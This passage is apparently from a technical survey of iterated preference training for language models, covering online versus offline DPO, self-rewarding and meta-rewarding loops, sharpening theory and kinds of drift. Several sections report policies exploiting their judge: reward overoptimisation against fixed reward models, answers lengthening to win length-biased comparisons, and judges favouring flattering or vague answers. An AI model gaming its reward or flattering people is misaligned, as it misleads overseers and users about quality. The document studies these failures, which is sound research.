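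A fourth version in the paper, which also selected which answers to compare, needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match a single pass with 200,000. For each prompt it generated 16 answers, predicted the outcome of every possible comparison with 100 slightly different reward models, and collected a label for the pair where the predictions varied most. The tenfold reduction in labels therefore can't be credited to fresh feedback alone. The paper also predicts a thousandfold reduction at a million labels, but that figure is an extrapolation from fitted curves.

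Retraining from scratch in every round takes more computation than a single pass. After $k$ equal rounds, a developer who retrains on all the data so far each time has processed $(k+1)/2$ times as many examples. Asghari and colleagues' periodic version had about eight rounds, so it processed about 4.5 times as many. Dong and colleagues halved their training time by continuing from the previous policy. Small, continual updates avoid this repetition, but Asghari and colleagues found that existing online methods collapsed after a certain number of batches. They prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every training signal.

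### Gains without new labels

The argument from distribution shift depends on the judge receiving new information. The judge never changed in *RLHF Workflow* or in the earlier experiments that compared offline DPO with more frequent refreshes, but training in rounds still worked better than a single pass, so something else must be contributing.

Tang and colleagues gave an offline and an online method the same comparisons. The offline method trained the policy on them, while the online method trained a judge on them and had it compare new answers from the policy. Online training reached a higher peak on all four datasets, with a wide margin on two. It also generally did better when the two policies had moved equally far from the starting model, so a weaker penalty on that movement can't be the whole explanation. Extra training steps are also an unlikely explanation, because some offline runs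 had five times as many steps as the online ones. The researchers also tried several settings for the offline method and only one for the online method.

The researchers then tested whether online training does better because it covers a wider range of answers. They saved all the answers and labels from an online run, shuffled them, and trained a new policy offline on the result. Although this policy had the same training data in a different order, on most datasets it did little better than ordinary offline training. Using only answers from the best online policies didn't close the gap either. Online training seems to do better because the policy learns from answers it is currently likely to write.

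The gap varies in size. On comparisons from Chat Arena, a site where the public rates chatbots, training on the shuffled data came close to the online result. Light shuffling did no practical harm, and performance dropped only when the data were thoroughly mixed. Offline training also improved when the answers came from a model close to the starting policy. A developer limited to one pass can therefore recover some of the benefit by collecting comparisons on the model's own answers instead of reusing another model's.

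Mathematics gives a cleaner test because a program can check a final answer against the known solution and stays accurate however far the policy moves, so the first premise doesn't apply. Lanchantin and colleagues found that fresh answers still helped. On the Math500 benchmark, accuracy rose from 47.4% to 53.7% with offline DPO, and to 58.9% when the policy wrote new answers after every 100 updates. The benefit can't come from repairing the judge. Training on fresh answers corrects the mistakes the policy makes now, rather than mistakes from a fixed dataset that it may no longer make.

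*Large Language Model Post-Training* describes a limit to this benefit. If a model almost never writes a certain kind of good answer, more rounds will rarely produce one for the judge to reward.

### How much an offline method can recover

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) traces much of the advantage to the separate judge. A judge fitted to a set of comparisons can't contain more information than they do, but it can make better use of them. In DPO the policy acts as its own judge, through the ratio between its probabilities and the reference model's. When the researchers trained a separate reward model of the same size on the same data, it predicted the true preferences more accurately than the policy did.

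They suggest that the policy is too flexible for the task. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, the reward model's last layer has about 2,000 parameters, while the policy's has about 103 million. When they replaced the training labels with random ones, the policy memorised them but the reward model could not. Because the reward model is less able to memorise noise in the data, it is more likely to learn the general pattern.

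The main experiment trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy on about 4,700 prompts, using a third of them in each of three rounds. A larger reward model stood in for people's true preferences. The judge was trained once on the original comparisons and got no new labels.

| Training method | Average win rate | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3% | 0.92 hours |
| Preference distillation (offline) | 68.0% | 1.55 hours |
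| Three rounds of DPO with a separate judge | 72.7% | 2.67 hours |

The policy overtook offline DPO only in the third round. Its win rate was 41.2% after the first round and 61.8% after the second. When the policy acted as its own judge, its win rate after three rounds was 66.8%. By that comparison, about 3.5 points of the 9.4-point advantage over offline DPO came from the rounds and the other 5.9 from having a separate judge.

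*Preference distillation* is meant to provide the benefit of the judge without the rounds. The developer trains a reward model on the original comparisons and uses it to estimate how likely each recorded winner was to win. DPO then trains the policy towards a mixture of the recorded result and this estimate. If the reward model gives the winner a 70% chance and the two count equally, the target is 85%, where ordinary DPO would use 100%. The policy learns to treat a narrow win differently from a clear one without generating new answers.

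In this experiment, using the estimated probabilities without repeated rounds recovered half of the gap and took 58% as long. Zhang and colleagues call the result comparable to that of the rounds. The method may suit a developer with little computing power, but it isn't a full replacement. The estimated probabilities also helped when training was repeated, and three rounds that used them reached 74.3%.

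*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) describes another offline remedy, which reweights the old comparisons to approximate training on the current policy's own answers. This reduces the harm from distribution shift, but it adds no new judgments. In the word-count example, no weighting of the answers at 50 and 150 words would show that quality falls after 200.

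Offline methods had a clear advantage when the labels were very noisy. With 30% of the original labels reversed, Zhang and colleagues' three rounds reached 54.4%, ahead of offline DPO at 49.1% but behind distillation at 59.6%. With 45% reversed, offline DPO reached 37.6% and distillation 39.9%, while the repeated rounds fell from 19.3% after the first round to 12.8% after the second and 11.3% after the third. At that level of noise, the judge had learned almost nothing useful, and each round trained the policy on more of the judge's mistakes.

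## Models that judge their own answers

A model can score its own answers and train on the scores, with no new human judgment after the start. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) accept that this process can't add information, but argue that the model can still learn to make better use of what it already contains. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, so a model that can pick out its better answers can learn to write them more often.

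Suppose a model begins its answer with "Yes" 60% of the time and "No" 40% of the time. After "Yes" it has three equally likely continuations, and after "No" only one. A program that picks the most likely word at each step will start with "Yes" and produce an answer with a probability of 20%, although the "No" answer has a probability of 40%. The model can easily compute the probability of any given answer, but searching all possible long answers for the most probable one takes far too much computation.

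Huang and colleagues approximated this search with seven models on six tasks by sampling 50 answers and keeping the most probable one. This often beat choosing the most likely word at each step. Training on the selected answers can then teach the model to give such answers without the search. How much a loop gains this way depends on how closely the model's own scores match people's preferences.

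### Self-rewarding language models

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, describe the best-known loop of this kind, which they ran on Meta's Llama 2 70B:

1. The team fine-tunes the model on seed data, consisting of 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. A model wrote the judgments, and the team kept those whose scores ranked the answers as people had.
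2. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts, using the method from Self-Instruct.
3. The model being trained writes four candidate answers to each prompt.
4. The same model scores each answer out of 5, with one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It scores every answer three times, and the team takes the average.
5. The best and worst answers form a pair, unless their scores are equal.
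6. DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the updated model returns to step 2.

| Round | Training | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings | Average answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fine-tuning on the seed data | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| 2 | DPO on 3,964 self-judged pairs | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| 3 | DPO on 6,942 self-judged pairs | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

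Yuan and colleagues count the initial fine-tuning as a round, so the model trained on its own judgments only twice. The agreement column shows how often the model ordered two answers as people had. Agreement was 65.1% when the initial fine-tuning left out the judging examples, which came from human rankings. Including them added 13.6 points, and the two rounds of self-judging added another 3.

The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares the answers, with no correction for length. The answers more than doubled in length, so some of the improvement may reflect GPT-4's bias toward longer text. The researchers also compared answers to 50 instructions themselves, without knowing which model wrote each answer, and the later models again did better. This is evidence of a real improvement, although longer answers can sway people too.

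The model didn't improve on the mathematics and logic questions in AlpacaEval. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, accuracy fell from 60.3% after the seed training to 57.7% two rounds later. Yuan and colleagues conclude that their method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. They expected the gains to level off but stopped too early to see when.

### Training the judge as well

In the self-rewarding loop, DPO trains the model only to write answers, and any improvement in its judging is a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) also trains the model to judge. The model writes seven answers to each prompt and judges each one 11 times. It then acts as a *meta-judge* for the answer whose scores vary most. It compares the judgments of that answer in pairs and decides which one in each pair applies the scoring rules better. DPO trains the model on the best and worst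 judgments as well as on the best and worst answers.

The researchers also limited answer length when they chose the pairs. They treated answers with nearly the top score as equally good and made the shortest of them the winner. For example, if the scores for a prompt run from 3 to 5, the setting they used in the last round makes the winner the shortest answer scoring 4.2 or more and the loser the longest answer scoring 3.8 or less.

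Over four rounds of training that started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, the length-corrected win rate rose to 27.9%, 32.7%, 35.5% and 39.4%. Average response length rose only slightly, from 1,943 characters before the first round to 2,003 after the last. A self-rewarding model with the same length control but no judge training reached 35.5%.

That 4-point advantage is weaker evidence for training the judge than it seems. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds, and the two methods were 0.6 points apart after the third. Nearly all of the advantage appeared in the fourth round, when both methods trained the model only on answers. On Arena-Hard, which has harder questions, the final scores were 29.1% and 27.3%, each with a margin of error of about 2 points.

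After one round of judge training, the meta-judge chose the higher-scoring judgment 98% of the time, up from 63%. The judge learned to give higher scores, and after two rounds its average for a fixed set of answers had risen from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5. With so many scores close to the maximum, it could no longer separate good answers from slightly better ones. Its agreement with human rankings improved at first, but the improvement didn't last.

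Keeping the judge fixed also causes problems, because the policy can learn to exploit it. This happened in *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment* (2025), which covers models that learn to answer questions by searching, whereas *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* covered general instructions. Retraining the judge on data from the loop greatly reduced the problem, and adding real data raised accuracy further.

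### The score inside a DPO model

A model trained with DPO can also judge answers without generating text, using the score $\beta\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ from its training. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer scores 0.30 if the policy is 20 times as likely as the reference to give it, and −0.07 if the policy is half as likely.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, use this score in a loop called DICE. The policy generates 16 answers to each prompt, and another pass of DPO trains it on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. The previous policy then becomes the new reference.

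On 500 pairs of the model's own answers, the built-in score agreed with GPT-4o's choices 69.8% of the time. A separate reward model, trained on the same comparisons as the policy from a public dataset labelled by GPT-4, agreed 62.4% of the time. In the preference distillation experiment, by contrast, a separate judge was more accurate than the policy's own score. The results may differ because DICE tested both judges only on this policy's answers, or because it used GPT-4o to decide which answer was better.

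Chen and colleagues found that the loop needed two additions. Without a length penalty, winning answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than losing ones, so they subtracted an amount from each answer's score for every character, chosen to make the lengths nearly equal. They also mixed some of the original GPT-4-labelled comparisons into the training data, so DICE still uses outside judgments, though it collects no new ones. The best share of original comparisons was half for a model based on Mistral 7B and a tenth for one based on Llama 3 8B.

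Length-corrected win rates rose for two rounds and then fell in the third, from 20.7% to 14.0% for the Mistral-based model and from 27.6% to 20.6% for the Llama-based one. Both rates were still slightly above their starting points. Chen and colleagues suspect that reusing the same prompts in every round contributed to the fall, but they didn't test new ones.

### Two judges in one model

A self-rewarding model that trains with DPO can judge an answer by writing a score or by calculating the built-in one. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, compared the two methods in a Mistral 7B model. The methods disagreed on about half of the pairs, as would be expected by chance. On new pairs, the disagreement grew from 49.5% in the first round to 52.5% in the third.

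The researchers responded with a method called SCIR. When one judge is confident about a pair, training pulls the other judge's probability towards the confident judge's. DPO then uses only the pairs on which both judges choose the same answer. SCIR also penalises length and averages the written judgments over four versions of the judging prompt.

The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for the loops described so far. "Start" is the model just before it first trained on its own judgments.

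| Loop and model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding, Mistral 7B Instruct | 23.5% | 26.7% | 24.8% | 24.0% | – |
| SCIR, Mistral 7B Instruct | 22.1% | 28.8% | 34.8% | 35.0% | – |
| Self-rewarding with length control, Llama 3 8B Instruct | 25.5% | 26.9% | 30.4% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Meta-rewarding, Llama 3 8B Instruct | 25.5% | 27.9% | 32.7% | 35.5% | 39.4% |
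| DICE, Mistral-based | 12.7% | 19.0% | 20.7% | 14.0% | – |
| DICE, Llama-based | 18.2% | 25.1% | 27.6% | 20.6% | – |

In the first row, the corrected win rate fell after round one, but the uncorrected rate kept rising, from 26.1% to 28.4%, as the answers grew from 1,916 to 2,871 characters. Anyone looking only at the uncorrected rate would have concluded that the loop was still working.

SCIR raised the corrected rate of a weaker model, Mistral 7B without its developer's instruction tuning, from 10.8% to 24.9%. Consistency training accounts for only part of this gain. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the last round without it, the rate still rose from 18.5% to 22.7%, compared with 24.9% for the full method. On a public test of judging, the labels were more accurate when both judges agreed than when either judged alone. But two judges that share the same weights can still make the same mistake,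 and no consistency check inside the model would reveal it.

### Judging mathematics one step at a time

A score out of 5 gives a model little information about where a long calculation went wrong. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the model judges each step of a solution. At every step it writes six possible continuations, compares them in pairs, keeps the one with the most wins, and goes on from there. DPO trains it to prefer the best continuation to the worst.

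They tested Qwen2.5-Math models with 7 and 72 billion parameters. After three rounds of self-judging, average accuracy on six mathematics tests rose from 51.3% to 55.7% for the smaller model and from 55.9% to 60.6% for the larger. With ordinary self-rewarding, the smaller model's accuracy went from 51.9% to 53.1%, while the larger model's rose from 57.1% to 58.7% and then fell to 55.8%.

These averages are sensitive to a few questions, because two of the six tests contain only 30 and 40 problems. Six extra correct answers on those tests account for nearly two thirds of the smaller model's gain. Its rise from 69.5% to 73.3% on the larger MATH test is better evidence. The loop used no new labels after the seed data, but OpenAI's o1 model wrote the judgments in that data. The team kept those that matched a reward model trained on a public dataset of labelled solution steps.

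### What a closed loop amplifies

The simplest way for a model to judge an answer is to use the answer's own probability. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyse a loop in which the reward in round $t$ is $r_t(x,y) = \log\pi_t(y\mid x)$. Each round takes the current model as its reference. If the KL penalty has weight $1/\beta$ (the reverse of the earlier notation, so a larger $\beta$ now means a weaker penalty), the best new policy is

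$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_t(y\mid x)^{1+\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_t(y'\mid x)^{1+\beta}}$$

Each round raises every probability to the power $1+\beta$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. With $\beta = 1$, that means squaring. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| After round 1 | 46% | 36% | 18% |
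| After round 2 | 58% | 34% | 9% |
| After round 3 | 73% | 25% | 2% |

Researchers call this process *sharpening*. Each answer's share in each round is the same whichever answer people prefer. If they prefer A, the model gives the preferred answer more and more often. If they prefer C, the preferred answer almost disappears after three rounds. If they prefer B, its share rises slightly in the first round and then falls, even though the rule never changes.

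Part of the sharpening comes from moving the reference, as in the earlier example with a fixed judge. If the reward had stayed at $\log\pi_0$ while the reference moved, three rounds would have raised the starting probabilities to the fourth power and brought A to 58%. Updating the reward as well raises them to the eighth power and brings A to 73%.

Sharpening can improve a model on average even when its most likely answer is often wrong. Suppose the model starts with these three probabilities on 100 prompts, and people prefer A, its most likely answer, on 60 of them and B on the other 40. At first the model gives the preferred answer 38% of the time. This rises to 54% after three rounds, and with more rounds it approaches 60%, the share of prompts on which people prefer A.

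Real training doesn't follow this rule exactly, because it shares information between prompts. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, rewarding answers to which the model gave high probability. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial tendency, right or wrong. In the other three, its top answer switched between right and wrong. Training on problems where the model favoured a wrong answer could also correct its answers to other problems, which the simple example doesn't allow for.

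He and colleagues also ran longer training on about 17,000 problems. The model answered each problem several times and received a reward for each answer that matched the most common one. At first this worked at least as well as training on the correct answers. Later, the model's answers agreed more and more while accuracy fell. The researchers varied four training settings across five kinds of self-generated reward, and nearly every combination eventually got worse. Even the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

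Different rewards led to different failures. Rewarding the total probability of an answer led to very short answers, since every extra word lowers the total. Rewarding average certainty per word led to repetition, because repeated words are easy to predict. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) covers more models and subjects. In its experiments, majority voting succeeded only with models specialised in mathematics, and one general model improved on science questions before collapsing after 500 steps. Rewarding the model's certainty failed in every setting.

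These experiments used questions with checkable answers and rewards much simpler than a written judgment, so the 1,000-step limit may not apply to self-rewarding models in general. He and colleagues are more optimistic about rewards from an outside check, such as running a program or verifying a proof, because such a check doesn't depend on the model's own assessment of its answer.

### The theorem about poor starting models

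Fu and colleagues prove that repeated rounds can overcome one kind of bad start. They call a model poor if it spreads its probability thinly, and measure this by

$$\kappa_0 = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_0(y_0^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

where $y_t^*(x)$ is the most probable answer under the model after round $t$. In the three-answer example $\kappa_0$ is 2.5, and three rounds reduce the same measure to 1.4. For long answers it can be enormous. If the likeliest next word never has a probability above 90%, a 100-word answer gives a $\kappa_0$ of at least 38,000.

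They first show that in hard cases a single update from $n$ examples leaves the model unsure of its own favourite on a share of prompts that grows with $\sqrt{\kappa_0/n}$. For $T$ rounds with $n$ examples each, they prove that

$$\mathbb{P}_x\big[\pi_T(y_T^*(x)\mid x)\le 1-\delta\big] \;\lesssim\; \frac{a + b_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,n^{1/2}}, \qquad a = c^{-1/2}, \qquad b_T = \kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1+\sqrt{cn}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

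The left side is the share of prompts on which the final model gives its favourite answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. On the right, $c$ is the lowest probability the model gives its favourite on any prompt in any round, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the favourite and the runner-up. The sign $\lesssim$ leaves out constants and logarithms.

Only the term $b_T$ contains $\kappa_0$, and this term shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. With $n = 10{,}000$, $c = 0.01$ and $\kappa_0 = 50$, $b_T$ is 7.1 after one round, 2.1 after two and 0.6 after three. The other term, $a$, stays at 10.

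Fu and colleagues describe that constant term as independent of the starting model, but their definition of $c$ includes the starting model. This means $\kappa_0$ can never exceed $1/c$, so the shrinking term is never larger than the constant one. If the starting model has very low confidence on even one prompt, $c$ is small and the guarantee is weaker however many rounds follow, because only part of the starting model's effect decays exponentially.

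The theorem also requires $\beta$ to be at most about $1/\sqrt n$. This fits the paper's training loss, where $\beta$ multiplies the penalty, as in DPO, and the power is $1+1/\beta$. The two versions agree at $\beta = 1$, the value in the example. With 10,000 examples, the condition implies a power of at least about 100 in each round, which sharpens far more than squaring does.

The theorem shows that the model becomes more consistent with itself. The formula doesn't include people's preferences, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds don't aim to fit an external preference. The proof requires the reward to be the model's own log-probability. It doesn't cover loops that use written scores, such as self-rewarding and meta-rewarding, because a written score can be low for an answer the model often gives.

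The theorem implies agreement with people only if the model's most probable answer is usually the one they prefer. Developers can test this before starting the loop by comparing the model's most probable answers with people's choices on a sample of prompts. If the two match on 90% of prompts, sharpening can bring the model's answers close to that level of agreement. If they match on only 30%, the theorem guarantees that the model will grow more confident in answers that people mostly reject.

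## How models drift from round to round while preferences stay the same

A model drifts when its behaviour moves away from what people want over several rounds, even though their preferences have not changed. In a simulation, researchers can keep preferences constant by replacing people with a fixed program. With real users, a developer can check whether preferences have changed by asking raters to compare some of the old answers again. If the raters make the same choices as before, a fall in the newest model's ratings is probably due to drift.

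Falling ratings don't reveal the cause. There are at least four kinds of drift, each with its own sign and test:

| Kind of drift | Sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Overoptimisation | The judge's score rises while people's ratings fall | Have people, or a judge that played no part in training, rate every version |
| Forgetting | One skill gets worse, and a sound judge scores it lower too | Run the same test of each skill on every version |
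| Loss of variety | Answers to the same prompt become more alike | Sample many answers to each prompt and count the different ones |
| Build-up of a judge's bias | One feature, such as length, moves the same way in every round | Show the judge pairs that differ only in that feature, and compare its choices with people's |

Distinguishing the causes of drift matters because they need different remedies. A better judge can correct overoptimisation, for example, but it won't restore a skill that the training data no longer cover.

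### Overoptimisation over four rounds

When a policy trains against a fixed reward model, that model's scores almost always go up. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that, by people's standards, the answers improve only at first and then often get worse. The earlier word-count example followed this pattern. Training in rounds replaces the reward model with one trained on the policy's latest answers. That might fix the problem, or it might only give the policy a new reward model to exploit in each round.

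Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this in a simulation. A reward model with 7 billion parameters, which they call the gold model, stood in for people. The policy had 410 million parameters. In each of four rounds, it wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model determined which was better. A smaller reward model, with 70 million parameters in the main experiments, learned from these choices, and reinforcement learning then trained the policy against this smaller model for 6,000 steps. The researchers ran each setting with eight random seeds, except for one with four.

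Every 300 steps, they scored the policy's answers to 2,000 other instructions with both reward models. Since the gold model never changed, any fall in the scores it gave was drift. The penalty for moving away from the starting model had a coefficient of $\beta = 0.0001$, so a policy with a KL divergence of 200 lost only 0.02 points. This let the policy move far enough for overoptimisation to show.

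Overoptimisation was clear in round one, where the gold score collapsed to below zero beyond a KL divergence of about 200. In later rounds, the small judge's scores came closer to the gold scores and the policy's gold score rose, but most of the improvement came by round three. Some overoptimisation remained after round four in every setting.

Average scores also didn't show all of the disagreement between judges. Two judges can give similar scores to a typical answer but very different scores to the top 1%, and training pushes the policy toward that top 1%. Wolf and colleagues therefore compared the whole distribution of scores from each judge. Once the policy had moved far from the answers in the judge's training data, the two distributions separated again in every round, fastest in the first.

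The researchers varied three parts of the procedure. First, they trained the small judge on only the newest 1,000 comparisons, a sample of constant size from all rounds, or everything collected so far. Using everything worked best. However, by round four the judge trained on everything had four times as many comparisons as the others, and the mixed sample did only slightly better than the newest comparisons alone. The advantage therefore seems to come mostly from the amount of data and much less from including older answers.

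In the setting with only the newest comparisons, the judge had no more data in round four than in round one, yet the policy did far better. More data can't explain that improvement, so it supports the case for fresh feedback, although this was the setting with only four seeds.

A developer can also keep the old judges instead of the old data. Wolf and colleagues tried three ways of combining all the judges so far: averaging their scores, taking the lowest score, and averaging their weights into a single model. With 70-million-parameter judges, none clearly beat using the latest judge alone. With 160-million-parameter judges, the average score and the lowest score both worked much better, and by round four they came close to the results of keeping all the data.

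The policy's starting point mattered most. Restarting every round from the original fine-tuned model was the safest option. When each round continued from the last policy, the policy overoptimised again in round two and never recovered, with an average gold score at or below zero in rounds three and four. Its answers had also become less varied, so later rounds had fewer alternatives to reward. Starting each round between the previous round's starting and final weights led to steady improvement on average, but the runs that had overoptimised most did not recover.

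Restarting means that the policy has to relearn everything in each round and can improve only as much as one round of training allows. Progress carries over through the judge instead. Anthropic's weekly rounds worked the same way. Wolf and colleagues expect the compromise to catch up with more rounds or larger judges, but four rounds were too few to tell.

The simulation also uses a policy that is tiny by current standards, although the researchers note that in earlier single-round experiments the policy's size did not change the shape of the overoptimisation curve. A more serious limit is that the gold model both supplies the labels and serves as the measure of true quality. Human judges get tired, disagree with each other and believe mistakes that are stated confidently. And if the policy found answers that the gold model scored too highly, they would count as improvements. The results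 are therefore better evidence of how the settings compare than of how much overoptimisation would remain with human judges.

### Forgetting in Llama 2

A neural network stores all its skills in the same weights, so training it on one kind of answer can damage its ability to write another. Meta saw this in 2023 while building five successive preference-trained versions of its chat model Llama 2. For the early versions, the latest model wrote several answers to each prompt, and Meta fine-tuned the next version on the answer that a reward model scored highest.

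The third version learned only from answers that the second had written, and it was worse than the earlier versions at writing rhyming lines. This kind of loss can compound. If each version wrote good rhymes 80% as often as the one before, the fourth would write them about half as often as the first.

Overall scores can hide such a loss. Meta's own reward models began to score Llama 2 above ChatGPT on both helpfulness and harmlessness at about the same stage as its rhymes got worse. Suppose 2% of test prompts ask for poems, and the win rate on them falls from 60% to 30%. This lowers the overall win rate by only 0.6 points, which a one-point improvement on all the other prompts more than offsets. The self-rewarding model described earlier may be a similar case, since its win rate rose while its school mathematics got worse.

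Meta responded by bringing back the best answers from all the earlier versions and training on them alongside the new ones. It reported that this improved performance considerably and solved the problem, but gave no figures. It had noticed the loss of rhyming by reading samples, not through a systematic test. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has shown how much of the recovery came from the old answers.

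In Wolf and colleagues' simulation, training on old comparisons made the judge more accurate, while in Llama 2, training on old answers helped the policy keep skills it was losing. Meta's later recipe for Llama 3 kept old comparisons for the reward model but not for DPO. Reusing either kind of old data is safe only while preferences stay the same, so a loop that has to follow changing preferences may need to give old data less weight.

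Meta also tested for overoptimisation outside a simulation, by scoring versions of Llama 2 with a second, more general reward model trained on a range of public comparisons. The two reward models' scores did not diverge, and Meta suggested that regular updates might be why. This check is easy to run, but it can't detect a fault that both reward models share, so Meta had people rate the major versions too.

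### Loss of variety

Choosing the best answer from a batch and training on it makes the next batch less varied. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) works out what happens when this process repeats indefinitely. The paper starts from image generators such as Midjourney, which shows users four pictures and lets them pick one. The chosen pictures end up in datasets that developers use to train later models.

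In their analysis, the model $p_t$ produces $K$ candidates, a user picks one according to the Bradley-Terry formula extended to $K$ options, and the next model learns to reproduce the picks. As $K$ grows, the update approaches

$$p_{t+1}(y) = p_t(y)\,\frac{e^{r(y)}}{\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim p_t}\big[e^{r(y')}\big]}$$

An answer becomes more common if its $e^{r}$ is above the current average and rarer if it is below. After $t$ rounds, the result is the same as one pass of RLHF from the original model with $\beta = 1/t$, so the penalty gets weaker with each round, as it does when a developer makes each round's policy the new reference. With $K$ candidates, no answer's probability can grow by more than a factor of $K$ in one round, so the change is slower when $K$ is small.

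Suppose a prompt has three answers with scores of 1, 0.9 and 0, and the model at first gives each a third of the time. In the last row of the table, half of the training data in every round is reference data, meaning answers drawn from the starting distribution.

| | A (score 1) | B (score 0.9) | C (score 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 10 rounds on chosen answers only | 73% | 27% | under 0.01% |
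| 30 rounds on chosen answers only | 95% | 5% | under 0.01% |
| 10 or more rounds, half reference data | 42% | 37% | 21% |

People only slightly prefer A to B, picking A 52.5% of the time when given just those two. But after 30 rounds of training, the model gives A 95% of the time.

Whether this counts as drift depends on what the model is meant to produce. If everyone wants the highest-scoring answer, the model is only getting better at giving it. But C beats A in 27% of direct comparisons, possibly because about a quarter of users always prefer C. In that case, the model has stopped serving those users even though their preferences haven't changed.

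Ferbach and colleagues prove that when a model trains only on chosen answers, the average reward converges to the highest available, and the variance of the reward falls to zero. Answers that tie exactly for the top score keep their original proportions, while everything else disappears. They also prove a lower limit on the improvement in each round:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}\big[e^{r}\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{p_t}\big[e^{r}\big] + \frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}\big[e^{r}\big]}{e^{r_*}}$$

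Here $r_*$ is the highest possible score. The guaranteed gain is proportional to the remaining variance. In the example, the variance after ten rounds is about a fortieth of its initial value, so the guaranteed gain for the next round has shrunk by the same factor. Selection reduces the differences it depends on, which is one reason to expect diminishing returns even with a perfect judge.

Ferbach and colleagues show that when reference data are added in every round, the model stays within a bounded distance of the reference distribution while still earning a higher reward than it did at the start. However, reference data preserve variety whether or not it is useful. In the table, the model keeps B, but it also goes on giving C 21% of the time, whether C is a minority taste or a bad answer.

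Ferbach and colleagues tested their results on simple synthetic data and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, but not on language models. A follow-up, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), describes a CIFAR-10 model that produced more and more aeroplanes over repeated retraining because its simulated users liked them best. Adding real pictures pulled the output back towards the original mixture, but a limited number of them was not enough when some users chose pictures maliciously.

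*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to users whose tastes shift towards what the model shows them. If the model trains only on chosen answers, whichever answer has an early advantage eventually dominates, so the final result depends on the starting point. Adding enough reference data makes the system settle in the same place wherever it began.

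*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) uses a similar equation to analyse reinforcement learning of language models on problems with checkable answers. Within a group of similar solutions, those with an above-average advantage become more common and the others become less common. Biologists use equations of this form, called replicator dynamics, to describe how the fitter variants in a population displace the rest. A model trained this way can lose whole strategies for solving a problem, including ones it might need for a harder problem later.

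A developer can check whether a model is narrowing by asking it each question 50 times. The model is narrowing if its accuracy on a single attempt rises from version to version while it solves fewer problems at least once in 50 attempts. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model samples, restores some variety, and values above 1 flatten the model's probabilities. When Meta sampled batches of 10 to 100 answers from Llama 2 after preference training, the best answer in each batch was strongest at temperatures of 1.2 to 1.3. Meta concluded that developers need to readjust the temperature as versions change. A higher temperature helps only with answers that still have some probability, and in the example, C has almost none after ten rounds.

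### Biases that a judge brings to every round

A judge can be right about most comparisons and still slightly but consistently favour some irrelevant feature. Suppose two answers are equally good, but a reward model gives the more confident one 0.2 extra points. With $\beta = 1$ and a fixed reference model, the best policy gives the confident answer 55% of the time, however many rounds there are. If each round's policy becomes the next reference, that share rises to 65% after three rounds and 88% after ten. Answers may keep improving in other ways, so the overall rating need not fall as it does in overoptimisation.

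In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured such preferences in four reward models and three commercial language models acting as judges. They rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, then rewrote them again without it, so that both versions in each pair were rewrites. For each of five features, people judged 100 pairs, with three votes per pair.

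The models chose answers formatted as lists 89.5% of the time and longer answers 60.1% of the time. The preference for lists is less worrying, though stronger, because people also liked lists, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. For vague answers and unnecessary jargon, the disagreement was above 50%. The commercial models chose flattering answers about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A strong preference is a bias only if people don't share it, so a developer has to compare the judge's choices with people's to identify one.

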